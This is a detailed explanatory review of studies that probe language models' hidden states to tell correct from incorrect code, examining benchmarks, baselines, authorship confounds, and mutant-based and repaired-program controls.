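| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 59.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 71.2 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 76.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 47.4 | 52.2 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 80.6 |

CodeRSA achieved 31 to 41 percent of the possible improvement over random choice here. It beat the coder's probability and the product in all 12 combinations of these four models and three benchmarks, and it beat a method that favors the candidate most similar to the others in 10.

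The contrast between instructions contributes less than these results suggest. Used alone, the pairwise count beat the coder's probability in only 6 of the 12 combinations. A version closer to the original framework, which included the division by the total, gave mixed results against the simpler product. CodeRSA is also slower, taking 3.16 seconds per task in one test, compared with 0.42 for the product.

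The revision also includes a newer test of the product. The product beat the coder's probability in nine combinations, by 0.2 to 4.3 points, tied in one and lost in two. However, with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on a version of MBPP, the product lowered accuracy from 77.6 to 69.6 percent, which is worse than random choice.

### Do these methods justify comparing hidden states?

Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues cite the three papers for the claim that contrasting two unlabeled examples can reveal meaningful distinctions. The claim is well supported for selecting programs, since the model isn't told which candidate is correct and the comparisons usually improve the choice. The methods don't need the few labels that LAT uses to choose a sign, because a higher probability already favors a program, and LLMCodeChoice prompts a model to pick the output directly.

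These methods differ in how directly they contrast two examples. Fan and colleagues compare the outputs of different programs. Zhang and colleagues score each program separately and then sort the scores. Cao and colleagues mainly compare how well one program fits different instructions, using the other candidate programs to supply those instructions. None of the methods subtracts one program's hidden state from another's or looks for a direction that represents correctness.

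LAT needs a difference in hidden states that is consistent across tasks and present at the last token. A difference in probabilities doesn't establish this. Language models compute probabilities from hidden states, so two programs with different probabilities must differ in some hidden states, but any two programs do. A probability can favor the correct program because of a few tokens in the middle, and the hidden states there may differ in unrelated ways from one task to the next.

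CCS and the original version of LAT are closer precedents, but their pairs contain ordinary text, so evidence that the approach works for code has to come from experiments on code.

The three methods that Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues cite to justify their pairs would be more useful as baselines. Their paper compares LAT with length-normalized probability, the model's stated confidence and RankEF, a ranker trained on test results, but not with any of those three. The product would be the easiest to add, since it requires no labels and only one more pass through the model for each program.

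## Do correct and incorrect programs differ in a model's hidden states?

LAT finds directions for truth and risk in ordinary text, but hidden states may not differ as clearly between correct and incorrect programs. Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues tested this by taking one correct and three incorrect programs for each task and checking how often a LAT direction gave the correct one the highest score. They first posted the work in December 2025 as *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?* and presented it under its current title at a software engineering conference in April 2026.

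### Where the programs come from

Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues wanted to pair each reference solution with incorrect programs that were plausible rather than obviously broken. They therefore looked for models that could make realistic attempts but would often fail the tests.

For HumanEval, the small models were Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-1B and Granite-3.3-2B, which together made 30 attempts at each task. The experiment needed three failures per task, and 151 of the 164 tasks had that many. The other 13 were so easy that at least 28 of the 30 attempts passed.

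The second benchmark, BigCodeBench, has 1,140 harder tasks that call external libraries such as numpy and pandas. Its incorrect programs came from three much stronger models, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only one published solution per model was available, so Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues could use a task only if all three models had failed it. That left 457 tasks, or 40 percent. The models probably failed some of these tasks just because they are hard, but other tasks may have unclear descriptions or tests that check for something the description doesn't mention. In such cases the "incorrect" program may be a reasonable answer.

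To fit the direction, they pair each reference solution with one of the three failures, picked at random. The fitting prompt ends with the program, while the scoring prompt begins with "Consider the amount of correctness in the following code" and ends with "The amount of correctness in the code is".

The method finds the direction using hidden states at the end of a program, where nothing in particular prompts the model to assess correctness. It then computes scores from hidden states at the end of an unfinished sentence about correctness. This works only if correctness shifts the hidden state in about the same direction in both places.

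### One pair, from difference to score

Suppose that hidden states had two entries instead of several thousand. At one layer, the correct odd-number program's hidden state is (6, 3) and the incorrect one's is (4, 2), so the difference vector is (2, 1). Pairs from three other tasks give (−2, 0), (3, 0) and (−1, 1). The incorrect program came first in the pairs that gave (−2, 0) and (−1, 1).

The mean of the four vectors is (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it changes the odd-number pair's vector to (1.5, 0.5) and the others to (−2.5, −0.5), (2.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0.5). The variance is 4.25 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and the two entries are uncorrelated, so the first principal component lies along the first axis.

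If PCA returns this component as (−1, 0), the correct program scores −6 and the incorrect one −4. The correct program also scores lower in the other three pairs, so the sign step reverses the direction to (1, 0).

The other layers get their directions in the same way, and the validation pairs then decide which layer to use for scoring new programs.

This example mixes the order within the pairs, but it is unknown whether the experiment did. Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues describe subtracting one hidden state from the other without specifying which comes first. The README for the experiment's published code, sanadlab's *Representation Engineering for Source Code*, explains how to prepare the fitting, validation and test files but doesn't mention the order either.

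The order of the programs in each pair could affect the results. If the correct program always came first, the four vectors would be (2, 1), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (1, −1). Subtracting their mean would leave (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, −1), and the first principal component would lie halfway between the two axes, mixing correctness equally with whatever the second axis represents. If the experiment used a fixed order, PCA may have recovered less of the difference between correct and incorrect programs than the hidden states contain.

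### Choosing one program out of four

Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mistral-7B is a general-purpose model, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeLlama-7B and OpenCoder-8B specialize in code. In each of ten rounds, they used 10 percent of a benchmark's tasks to fit the direction, another 10 percent to choose the layer and the remaining 80 percent to test the direction.

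They compared LAT with three scores based on the model's output. The first is likelihood, the average log-probability of the program's tokens. The second is the model's rating of the program's correctness on the seven-point scale that Zou and colleagues used for truthfulness. This score is the average of the seven levels, spaced evenly from −1 to 1 and weighted by their probabilities. The third is the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the code is correct.

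The table gives the percentage of test tasks on which each score selected the correct program:

| Benchmark | Model | Likelihood | Rating | True or false | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Mistral | 5.7 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 51.1 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen | 5.0 | 38.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 4.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 50.3 |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 6.4 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 56.3 |
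| HumanEval | Mistral | 21.3 | 40.6 | 15.3 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval | Qwen | 36.8 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 60.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 21.3 | 28.9 | 26.5 | 41.4 |
| HumanEval | OpenCoder | 36.5 | 31.0 | 9.9 | 44.0 |

LAT was significantly better than every baseline in all eight rows. An accuracy of 50 percent among four programs is twice what chance would give. If the scores of correct and incorrect programs are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, it corresponds to ranking the correct program above any one incorrect program about 72 percent of the time.

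Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues report that random selection picks a correct program in 27.5 percent of BigCodeBench tasks and 30.6 percent of HumanEval tasks. One program in four is correct, so the expected figure is 25 percent, which Ribeiro and colleagues use in the follow-up. The reported figures match single random runs with 101 correct picks in 367 tasks and 37 in 121, and deviations of this size from 25 percent are common. The deviations make little difference to LAT's results in the table, but they matter for results close to chance.

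LAT's lead on HumanEval is a little smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports gains of 8.7 to 26.2 percentage points over the strongest baseline, but its figures for Qwen and OpenCoder use directions fitted on a different set of programs, and those directions happened to do better. With directions fitted on HumanEval, the gains range from 7.5 points for OpenCoder to 23.9 for Qwen. On BigCodeBench, they range from 13.3 to 28.8 points, counting random selection as a baseline.

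The baselines also have a disadvantage, because LAT uses labeled pairs from a fifth of the tasks and they use none. This matters most on BigCodeBench, where likelihood picks the correct program only 5 or 6 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, so likelihood distinguishes the programs, but with the wrong sign. A few labels would be enough to discover this. Rejecting the most probable program and guessing among the other three would be right 31 or 32 percent of the time. One possible reason for the reversal is that language models wrote all the incorrect programs.

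Some of the true-or-false results may not reflect any judgment of the code. Mistral and CodeLlama both have an accuracy of 23.7 percent on BigCodeBench, with a standard deviation of 0.0 across the ten rounds, even though the test tasks change each round. This would happen if the model gave all four programs the same score and the software then always picked the program in the same position. LAT's advantage over a working version of this baseline could therefore be smaller.

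### How much the result depends on the fitting pairs

LAT's accuracy varied more between rounds than the baselines' did. For Mistral on BigCodeBench, the standard deviation was 10.6 points for LAT, 0.8 for the rating and 0.4 for likelihood. Any two test sets share at least three quarters of their tasks, so differences between them can explain only a small part of LAT's variation. Most of the variation must come from which pairs were used to fit the direction and choose the layer.

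The choice of layer seems to be the larger problem for Mistral. Choosing the best layer in hindsight raises Mistral's average accuracy from 51.1 to 57.9 percent and lowers the standard deviation from 10.6 to 4.5 points. For the other three models on BigCodeBench, it adds only 3 to 5 points to accuracy. On HumanEval, which has 15 validation pairs compared with about 46 for BigCodeBench, it adds between 4.5 and 12.5 points.

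### Transfer from other programs

A developer who has no labeled programs for their tasks might use a direction fitted on other tasks. Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues tested this with two other sources of pairs. They used these pairs to fit the direction and to choose the sign and layer.

The first source is MBPP+, a set of 378 beginner programming tasks. GPT-4's failed attempts served as the incorrect programs, which gave 97 usable pairs. Each fit used about 24 of these pairs, and choosing the layer used another 24. The MBPP+ tasks are much simpler than the test tasks, with descriptions averaging 92 characters, compared with 451 in HumanEval and 663 in BigCodeBench.

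The second source is a synthetic set of 20 tasks. Llama-3.2-11B wrote each task along with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the experimenters don't mention running tests to confirm which was correct. They used five pairs for fitting and five for choosing the layer. With only five validation pairs, a layer with no information about correctness would have a 1 in 32 chance of ranking all five correctly.

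The table gives accuracy in percent, with the figure for the best layer in hindsight in parentheses:

| Tested on | Model | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on MBPP+ | Fitted on synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Mistral | 51.1 (57.9) | 47.8 (59.3) | 33.0 (48.4) |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen | 54.4 (57.1) | 40.2 (55.7) | 12.2 (39.4) |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 50.3 (55.0) | 25.8 (48.2) | 22.2 (39.0) |
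| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 56.3 (60.0) | 29.5 (44.2) | 30.5 (44.2) |
| HumanEval | Mistral | 49.3 (53.8) | 39.9 (58.4) | 38.1 (47.6) |
| HumanEval | Qwen | 60.7 (67.8) | 39.6 (65.6) | 63.0 (65.2) |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 41.4 (52.7) | 32.2 (49.6) | 25.5 (46.7) |
| HumanEval | OpenCoder | 44.0 (56.5) | 35.1 (52.4) | 47.8 (56.6) |

In all eight comparisons, directions fitted on MBPP+ did worse than directions fitted on the benchmark being tested, by an average of 12 points on HumanEval and 17 on BigCodeBench. CodeLlama's result on BigCodeBench was no better than guessing.

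However, the figures in parentheses suggest that the directions themselves transfer fairly well. When the best layer is chosen in hindsight, the average loss is only about 1 point on HumanEval and 6 on BigCodeBench. Picking the best of many layers after the test inflates both sides of this comparison, but luck can't explain accuracies this high. If accuracy at each of 32 layers came from independent random guesses, the best layer would reach only about 30 percent on BigCodeBench. Choosing the layer causes the larger loss, because the layer that best separates the simple MBPP+ programs is often a poor choice for harder ones.

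The synthetic pairs gave the most erratic results. Two models did worse on BigCodeBench than random selection, which has an expected score of 25 percent. CodeLlama scored 22.2 percent, which is close to chance, so its direction was roughly useless. Qwen scored 12.2 percent, which is much too low for guessing and means its directions favored incorrect programs.

The same Qwen directions, read at the same layers, were right 63.0 percent of the time on HumanEval, the highest accuracy in the experiment among directions whose layers were chosen without the test results. So the property they tracked must have been associated with correct programs in HumanEval and incorrect ones in BigCodeBench. The follow-up assembled the prompts differently and found the same reversal, with 53.4 percent accuracy on HumanEval and 10.3 percent on BigCodeBench. Testing these directions only on HumanEval would not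 have revealed their failure on BigCodeBench.

Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues also found that accuracy varied less between rounds when the pairs came from another source. For Mistral on BigCodeBench, the standard deviation was 0.8 points with pairs from MBPP+ and 10.6 with pairs from BigCodeBench itself. They suggest that outside data capture more general features, with somewhat lower accuracy, but a simpler explanation is the way they calculated the standard deviation. They split the MBPP+ pairs in four ways and averaged the four results before comparing rounds. According to sanadlab's README, the package stores one prepared set of these splits, so every round seems to have reused the same four directions. If so, the small standard deviation reflects only the changes in the test tasks, not how much accuracy would vary with other MBPP+ pairs.

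### What the follow-up changed

In the follow-up, Ribeiro and colleagues used the same four models and benchmarks to test whether these results depend on how the direction is extracted. After reproducing the published accuracies, they replaced the original prompts, whose parts were joined into one plain string, with more structured ones that, for example, used the chat format each model expects. With the original method and the new prompts, accuracy on BigCodeBench was 39.6 to 42.7 percent, compared with 50.3 to 56.3 percent in the first experiment. The change in format seems to have lowered accuracy by about 12 points on average, even though a prompt's format has nothing to do with whether a program is correct.

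They also varied which prompts mention correctness. This turned out to matter even more, especially for transfer. The table shows the accuracy of PCA directions at the last token, in percent, for two of the models. "Neutral" means that the prompt contains only the task and the program:

| Tested on | Fitting prompt | Scoring prompt | Qwen, same benchmark | Qwen, MBPP+ | OpenCoder, same benchmark | OpenCoder, MBPP+ |
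|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Neutral | Names correctness | 40.8 | 20.5 | 39.6 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench | Names correctness | Names correctness | 60.1 | 52.4 | 62.6 | 49.1 |
| HumanEval | Neutral | Names correctness | 56.0 | 27.3 | 42.2 | 22.9 |
| HumanEval | Neutral | Neutral | 68.9 | 78.1 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

On both benchmarks, the original combination did worse than a combination that used the same kind of prompt for fitting and scoring. Directions fitted on MBPP+ improved the most, and on HumanEval they did better than directions fitted on HumanEval. Mistral's results with MBPP+ also improved, from 32.2 to 50.9 percent on BigCodeBench and from 30.7 to 54.7 percent on HumanEval. Much of the apparent failure to transfer therefore came from fitting the direction under one prompt and using it under another.

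Matching the prompts isn't a general solution, though, because the better wording differs between the two benchmarks. With neutral prompts throughout, OpenCoder's MBPP+ directions reached 71.0 percent on HumanEval but only 19.1 percent on BigCodeBench. When both prompts mentioned correctness, the directions reached 32.5 percent on HumanEval and 49.1 percent on BigCodeBench. Someone with no labeled programs from the new tasks would not know which wording to use.

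Replacing PCA with the difference of means generally helped on both benchmarks, while the benefit of every other change depended on the benchmark. This could be explained by the original pairs having a fixed order, or by their having a mixed order and some other property varying more than correctness.

The best choice of token again depended on the benchmark. With the difference of means and neutral prompts, averaging the hidden states over the program's tokens gave 71 to 77 percent on BigCodeBench, compared with 48 to 54 percent at the last token. On HumanEval, the last token gave 65 to 75 percent and the average gave 50 to 64 percent. These results come from some of the best of 24 combinations that Ribeiro and colleagues tried, so they are somewhat optimistic estimates for new tasks. They are still well above the first experiment's results, which suggests that the original method missed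 much of the difference between correct and incorrect programs.

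## Is the difference between the programs correctness, or authorship and style?

LAT's success in the four-choice test doesn't prove that it detects correctness, because the correct and incorrect programs also differ in authorship. On both benchmarks, every correct program is the reference solution, and language models wrote all the incorrect ones. Authorship is therefore a confound, a property that varies with correctness and can be mistaken for it. The pairs that determine the direction, its sign and the layer have the same imbalance. A direction that reflected only whether a language model wrote the program, regardless of bugs, could pass every step of the procedure and get every test task right.

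Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues took the incorrect programs from several models so that the results wouldn't depend on the quirks of one model. This makes the incorrect programs more varied, but it doesn't remove the difference between them and the reference solutions.

### How recognizable are the reference solutions?

Likelihood was right in only 5 or 6 percent of BigCodeBench tasks, which suggests that the reference solutions there are easy to recognize. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these figures imply that always picking the least probable program would be right in about 57 to 61 percent of tasks. LAT was right in 50 to 56 percent. A rule that involves no judgment of the code might therefore do at least as well as LAT on this benchmark.

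This is an estimate, and the true figure could be lower if the scores have a different distribution. It also doesn't show that LAT's directions track likelihood. But it does suggest that a method can identify the reference solutions without checking for bugs.

Authorship may not be the only reason the correct programs have low likelihood. The test includes only tasks that three strong models had failed. If language models tend to make the same mistakes, they probably assign the highest likelihood to a wrong solution on these tasks. The correct program would then have low likelihood even if another language model had written it.

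On HumanEval, likelihood picked the reference solution in 21 to 37 percent of tasks, much closer to chance. Likelihood is therefore little help in identifying reference solutions there, though they may still be recognizable by their names or layout.

### Ranking a model's own programs

In a second experiment, Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues removed the difference in authorship from the test, but not from the pairs used for fitting. Each model wrote ten programs for every test task at a temperature of 1, which makes its samples varied. LAT then ranked the programs by score. A ranking succeeds at rank 1 if the top program passes the tests, and at rank 5 if any of the top five does.

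The table gives the percentage of tasks with a correct program at rank 1. The last column is for RankEF, the ranker trained on test results.

| Benchmark | Model | Random | Likelihood | LAT, same benchmark | LAT, MBPP+ | LAT, synthetic | RankEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Mistral | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
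| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| HumanEval | Mistral | 38.0 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 35.5 |
| HumanEval | Qwen | 64.5 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 28.1 | 85.1 | 81.0 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 35.5 | 39.7 | 35.5 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| HumanEval | OpenCoder | 76.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 80.2 | 75.2 |

On BigCodeBench, directions fitted on the same benchmark put a correct program first less often than random choice for all four models. Mistral's direction succeeded on 5 of the 367 tasks, compared with 13 for random choice, and the other models' directions each succeeded on three fewer tasks than random choice. These counts are small because the models could rarely solve tasks that much stronger models had failed, so the directions may be no worse than guessing.

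However, if the directions separated a model's own programs as well as they separated the programs in the four-choice test, they would rank a lone correct program first among ten about 29 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The results show no such improvement.

The ranking of the fitting sources also reversed. In the four-choice test on BigCodeBench, pairs from the same benchmark gave the best direction for every model. In this experiment, they gave the worst of the three directions for every model, while the synthetic pairs gave the best for three of the models. We would expect this if the same-benchmark directions relied partly on authorship, which helps find a reference solution but is useless when one model wrote all the candidates. The synthetic pairs couldn't introduce a difference in authorship, because one language model wrote both programs in each pair.

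The evidence for the reversal is weak. Across all four models, the synthetic directions succeeded in 81 of 1,468 cases, RankEF in 79, random choice in 68 and the same-benchmark directions in 51. The experiment also used only one of the ten rounds from the four-choice test, so it doesn't show how much the results would change with other fitting pairs.

LAT did better on HumanEval, but its results were uneven. Qwen's same-benchmark direction was about 21 points better than random choice. Authorship can't explain this gain, since Qwen wrote all the candidates, but likelihood alone achieved most of it. Mistral's direction was 3 points better than random choice, CodeLlama's was no better, and OpenCoder's was 13 points worse. Qwen's MBPP+ direction was 36 points worse than random choice, so it must have favored incorrect programs.

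### What the headline gains measure

The paper's summary makes these results sound much stronger. It reports that the best form of LAT improved pass@1 by an average of 21.3 percent on HumanEval and 51.1 percent on BigCodeBench. The summary doesn't give the rank for these gains, but the results show that it wasn't rank 1.

Even if we pick the best of the three LAT directions for each model after seeing the results, its top-ranked program gives an average relative gain of only about 2 percent over a single attempt on HumanEval. The share of tasks solved rose from 34.7 to 41.3 percent for Mistral and from 78.5 to 80.2 percent for OpenCoder, stayed at 85.1 percent for Qwen, and fell from 41.3 to 35.5 percent for CodeLlama. On BigCodeBench, the top-ranked program from the best direction did worse than a single attempt for both Qwen (7.1 compared with 7.4 percent) and OpenCoder (8.4 compared with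 11.4 percent).

This is partly because the single attempts used a temperature of 0.2, which keeps a model closer to its most probable program. A random choice among Qwen's ten varied programs was right only 64.5 percent of the time, so LAT had to improve on that by about 21 points to match a single low-temperature attempt.

The gains are larger when a developer can check several programs. With the same-benchmark direction, Mistral reached 64.5 percent at rank 5 on HumanEval, close to the ceiling of 67.8 percent, the share of tasks for which at least one of its ten programs was correct. Qwen reached 95.0 percent, with a ceiling of 95.9 percent. On BigCodeBench, OpenCoder's synthetic direction rose from 8.4 percent at rank 1 to 21.0 percent at rank 5.

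Any ranking scores higher when more of its top programs count, because five programs offer five chances to be right. If only one of ten candidates is correct, a random order puts it in the top five half of the time. According to the paper's summary, random selection improved on pass@1 by 32.5 percent on BigCodeBench, which is nearly two thirds of LAT's 51.1 percent gain, without looking at the programs. Improvement over random selection at the same rank is a fairer measure of LAT.

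### How LAT compares with a trained ranker

RankEF's training data include whether each program passed and what happened when it ran, such as the error it produced. No trained version was available, so Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues built one. They used CodeT5+, a language model for code, to write 100 programs for each of 5,000 tasks from APPS, another programming benchmark. They then ran the programs and trained CodeT5+ on the results.

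Training RankEF took 162 hours of GPU time and 10 hours of CPU time, while fitting a LAT direction and choosing its layer took an average of 3.75 seconds. LAT then needs about 0.4 seconds to rank the programs for one task, compared with 0.2 for RankEF. At that rate, a user would have to rank programs for about 3 million tasks before RankEF saved as much time as its training took. RankEF can rank programs without access to the hidden states of the model that wrote them. LAT needs the hidden states of the model it was fitted on, although that model can also read programs from other sources.

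Whether LAT ranks programs more accurately than RankEF depends on which LAT direction we use. For every model on HumanEval, at least one of the three directions beats RankEF at rank 1, but a user wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. If we use the same direction throughout, the synthetic direction beats RankEF in five of the table's eight rows, the same-benchmark direction in three and the MBPP+ direction in one. Only a few of the paper's comparisons in this experiment were statistically significant. The evidence that LAT ranks programs better than RankEF is therefore weak, and its main advantage is that it needs fewer resources.

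### The original explanation

Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues noticed that directions fitted on other data did relatively better in this experiment. They suggest that a model's internal signal of correctness may be more consistent when the model wrote all the candidates, but acknowledge that the different origins of the programs may partly explain the change. Authorship explains both why the synthetic directions improved and why the same-benchmark directions lost their lead at the same time, whereas greater consistency could explain only the improvement.

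The directions might represent the logic of the code, or they might represent patterns of syntax and wording that often accompany correct programs in the model's training data. These are hard to tell apart using programs that differ in many ways at once, so the researchers' next study included pairs that differ much less.

### Does the direction survive changes in method?

The August 2026 follow-up had two parts. In the first, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the original programs and varied the method, token position, prompts and source of the pairs. With four models and two benchmarks, this made 576 configurations.

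Directions fitted on pairs from the benchmark being tested could still pick out the reference solution after these changes, with average accuracy of 52 percent on BigCodeBench and 50 percent on HumanEval. With pairs from MBPP+, the averages were 35 and 43 percent. With synthetic pairs, they were 22 and 42 percent, so that direction was useless on BigCodeBench but still of some use on HumanEval.

Ribeiro and colleagues used analysis of variance to divide the variation in accuracy among the factors that produced it. On BigCodeBench, the source of the fitting pairs accounted for 75 percent of the variation, the choices of method, token and prompt together for 16 percent, and the model for 9 percent. On HumanEval, the source of the fitting pairs accounted for only 18 percent, the choices of method, token and prompt together for 42 percent, and the model for 40 percent.

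The large effect of the fitting source on BigCodeBench is compatible with authorship, since the same-benchmark pairs contrast the same kinds of authors as the test. Averaging over all the program's tokens worked best on BigCodeBench, which also fits this explanation, because style is spread throughout a program and an average should represent it well. But if a bug occurs in the middle of a program, an average might also preserve evidence of it that has faded by the last token. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, because all 576 configurations tested directions on reference solutions and programs by language models.

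### Programs that differ by one edit

In the second part, Ribeiro and colleagues built incorrect programs, called mutants, by making one small change to each reference solution. This technique comes from mutation testing, in which developers insert faults into working code to see if their tests catch them. In the task about odd numbers, a mutant might change only the test for even positions, from `idx%2==0` to `idx%2!=0`. The mutant and the reference solution then have the same author and style, and nearly the same length.

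A program made the changes using 20 kinds of edit, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, changing a constant, deleting a statement or making a function return `None`. It checked the types of the values to avoid obvious errors such as subtracting one string from another. The researchers ran every mutant and kept those that failed the benchmark's tests, which left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

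They then asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to rewrite the mutants without changing their behavior, for example by renaming variables. They ran each rewritten mutant and discarded it if it passed the tests or failed differently from the original mutant. This left 9,585 rewritten mutants for BigCodeBench and 1,262 for HumanEval. One set of fitting pairs used only mutants as the incorrect programs, and another used both mutants and rewritten mutants.

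Directions fitted on the simple mutants separated new mutants from their reference solutions with 83.3 percent accuracy on BigCodeBench and 71.6 percent on HumanEval. Each test compares two programs, so guessing would be right half of the time. If scores are normally distributed, the same-benchmark directions' accuracy in the four-choice test corresponds to ranking about 77 percent of pairs correctly on BigCodeBench and 74 percent on HumanEval. Separating mutants from reference solutions was therefore about as easy as the original task.

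But the directions found from mutants often failed on the original four-choice test. The table shows the accuracy of directions computed with the difference of means, averaged over the four models and all choices of token and prompt. It also shows whether the correct and incorrect programs in the fitting pairs have different authors.

| Source of the fitting pairs | Do the authors differ? | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
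|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | Yes | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| MBPP+ | Yes | 35.2 | 44.4 |
| Synthetic tasks | No | 21.5 | 42.6 |
| Mutants from the same benchmark | No, apart from one automatic edit | 19.6 | 47.6 |
| Mutants and rewritten mutants | In some pairs | 19.0 | 48.5 |

On BigCodeBench, only the two sources that always paired reference solutions with a language model's own attempts gave accuracy above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The mutants come from BigCodeBench's own tasks, yet they gave a worse direction than pairs from MBPP+. This suggests that much of the accuracy on BigCodeBench depends on authorship or something that accompanies it.

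On HumanEval, by contrast, the directions found from mutants were right 47.6 percent of the time, only about 5 points less than those found from the original pairs. The mutant pairs gave no information about which programs came from a language model, so this result is better evidence than the original four-choice result that a direction can track correctness. Accuracy ranged from 37.8 percent for CodeLlama to 60.7 percent for Qwen.

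Ribeiro and colleagues interpret the failure on BigCodeBench differently. They argue that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different problem from judging an independent attempt, which may use another algorithm. They also acknowledge that the automatic edits may not resemble the mistakes language models make. Authorship remains a possible explanation, because a language model's independent attempt differs from the reference solution in author, structure and type of error at the same time.

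Choosing the wrong layer explains part of the failure. When the researchers chose the layer using the original BigCodeBench pairs, the accuracy of the mutant directions rose from 19.6 to 32.9 percent. The best layer in hindsight gave 36.8 percent, still far below the 61.6 percent for directions fitted on the original pairs. The improvement to 32.9 percent is hard to interpret because the pairs used to choose the layer contrast reference solutions with a language model's work, so the researchers may have selected a layer where the direction separates the two kinds of author.

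The directions may score below chance because they track how natural the code looks. A function that returns `None` or tests `if True` looks odd, so among mutants the more natural program is usually the correct one. On BigCodeBench the reverse seems to hold, because the models assign lower probability to the reference solutions than to the failed attempts. A direction for naturalness would then do well on mutants and worse than chance on the four-choice test.

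This idea can't explain everything, since the mutant directions did much better on HumanEval than likelihood did. Researchers could test it by checking how closely the directions' scores follow likelihood within each task.

### Did the rewritten programs rule out style?

Adding the rewritten mutants hardly changed the results. Accuracy went from 19.6 to 19.0 percent on BigCodeBench and from 47.6 to 48.5 percent on HumanEval. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the directions don't seem to depend on surface features such as variable names. They also checked whether the Qwen model they studied benefited from rewrites by a larger Qwen model. Its accuracy fell slightly whenever they added the rewrites and kept the four-choice test the same.

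However, the researchers rewrote only the incorrect programs and kept the original reference solution as the correct member of every pair. Every rewritten program is therefore incorrect, so signs of rewriting could still help a direction separate wrong answers from right ones. The stable accuracy suggests that the rewrites added little new information to the directions, but it doesn't show how a correct program's score changes when its style does.

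The mutants have a similar weakness, since the incorrect program is always the edited one. Many of the edits may leave visible traces. For example, deleting a statement, the most common edit on BigCodeBench (about 31 percent of mutants), can leave a variable that the program computes but never uses. A direction could detect such traces without comparing the program with its task.

### Pairs that could separate the explanations

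A small example shows what better controls would measure. Suppose a researcher writes four programs for the task about odd numbers, combining both styles with both starting positions, and a direction gives them these invented scores:

| | Comprehension | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at position 0 (correct) | 5 | 2 |
| Starts at position 1 (incorrect) | 4 | 1 |

In the original pair, the correct comprehension scores 5 and the incorrect loop scores 1. The direction appears to work well here mostly because of style, which accounts for 3 of the 4 points of difference, while the bug accounts for only 1. If the loop were correct and the comprehension incorrect, they would score 2 and 4, and the direction would rank the incorrect program higher.

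Pairing a model's correct program for a task with its own incorrect one would remove much of this difference while keeping realistic mistakes. The ranking experiment already produced suitable programs. On HumanEval, Mistral wrote at least one correct program for about 82 of the 121 tasks, and most of its programs were wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues used programs like these only for testing, but fitting directions on them would show whether the result improves when the programs in each training pair have the same author. The two programs could still differ in length or algorithm.

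The researcher could also match the programs' lengths, either by keeping only pairs in which the two programs have about the same number of tokens or by choosing pairs so that the correct program is longer in half of them. Mutants come close to matched lengths, except those with a deleted statement, but neither study by Ribeiro and his colleagues reports matching lengths in the original four-choice test.

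A failed program and its repaired version match more closely than two separate attempts do. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025), Gros and Devanbu start with model-written programs that fail their tests and look for the smallest patch that makes each one pass. They don't just replace the program with the reference solution, because a failed attempt often needs only a small correction even when it looks quite different from the reference.

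Gros and Devanbu collected these patches to compare methods for estimating which lines of a program are likely to be wrong. The same pairs would also be useful for finding a direction, because the incorrect program contains a model's real mistake and the correct program is the edited copy. In mutant pairs, the incorrect program is the edited copy. A direction that only detects editing should therefore rank the programs correctly in mutant pairs and incorrectly in repaired pairs, while a direction for correctness should rank them correctly in both.

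*SemGuard* (2025) presents SemDiff, another set of closely matched pairs. Each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect solution with a lexical similarity above 0.9, and the dataset marks the line where their logic first diverges. SemDiff excludes programs that fail only because of syntax or runtime errors. Its markings also skip harmless differences, so if one program first renames a variable and later changes a branch condition, the mark is on the branch condition.

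They cut both programs off after the marked line, which leaves two fragments that differ only in their final line. They did this to train a separate model to catch errors while another model is still writing code. Such fragments would be useful for analyzing hidden states because almost all the text before the last token is the same. The fragments would also test whether a model detects the error when it first appears, before later code can provide a clue.

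The follow-up by Ribeiro and colleagues describes a third kind of pair, made by Kassem and colleagues. Kassem and colleagues had a language model insert one error from a fixed list of types into HumanEval and BigCodeBench solutions, then discarded the programs that still passed the tests. This gave 1,217 pairs. The errors may be more realistic than automatic edits, but Ribeiro and colleagues preferred their own mutants because inserting errors with a language model leaves some labels wrong.

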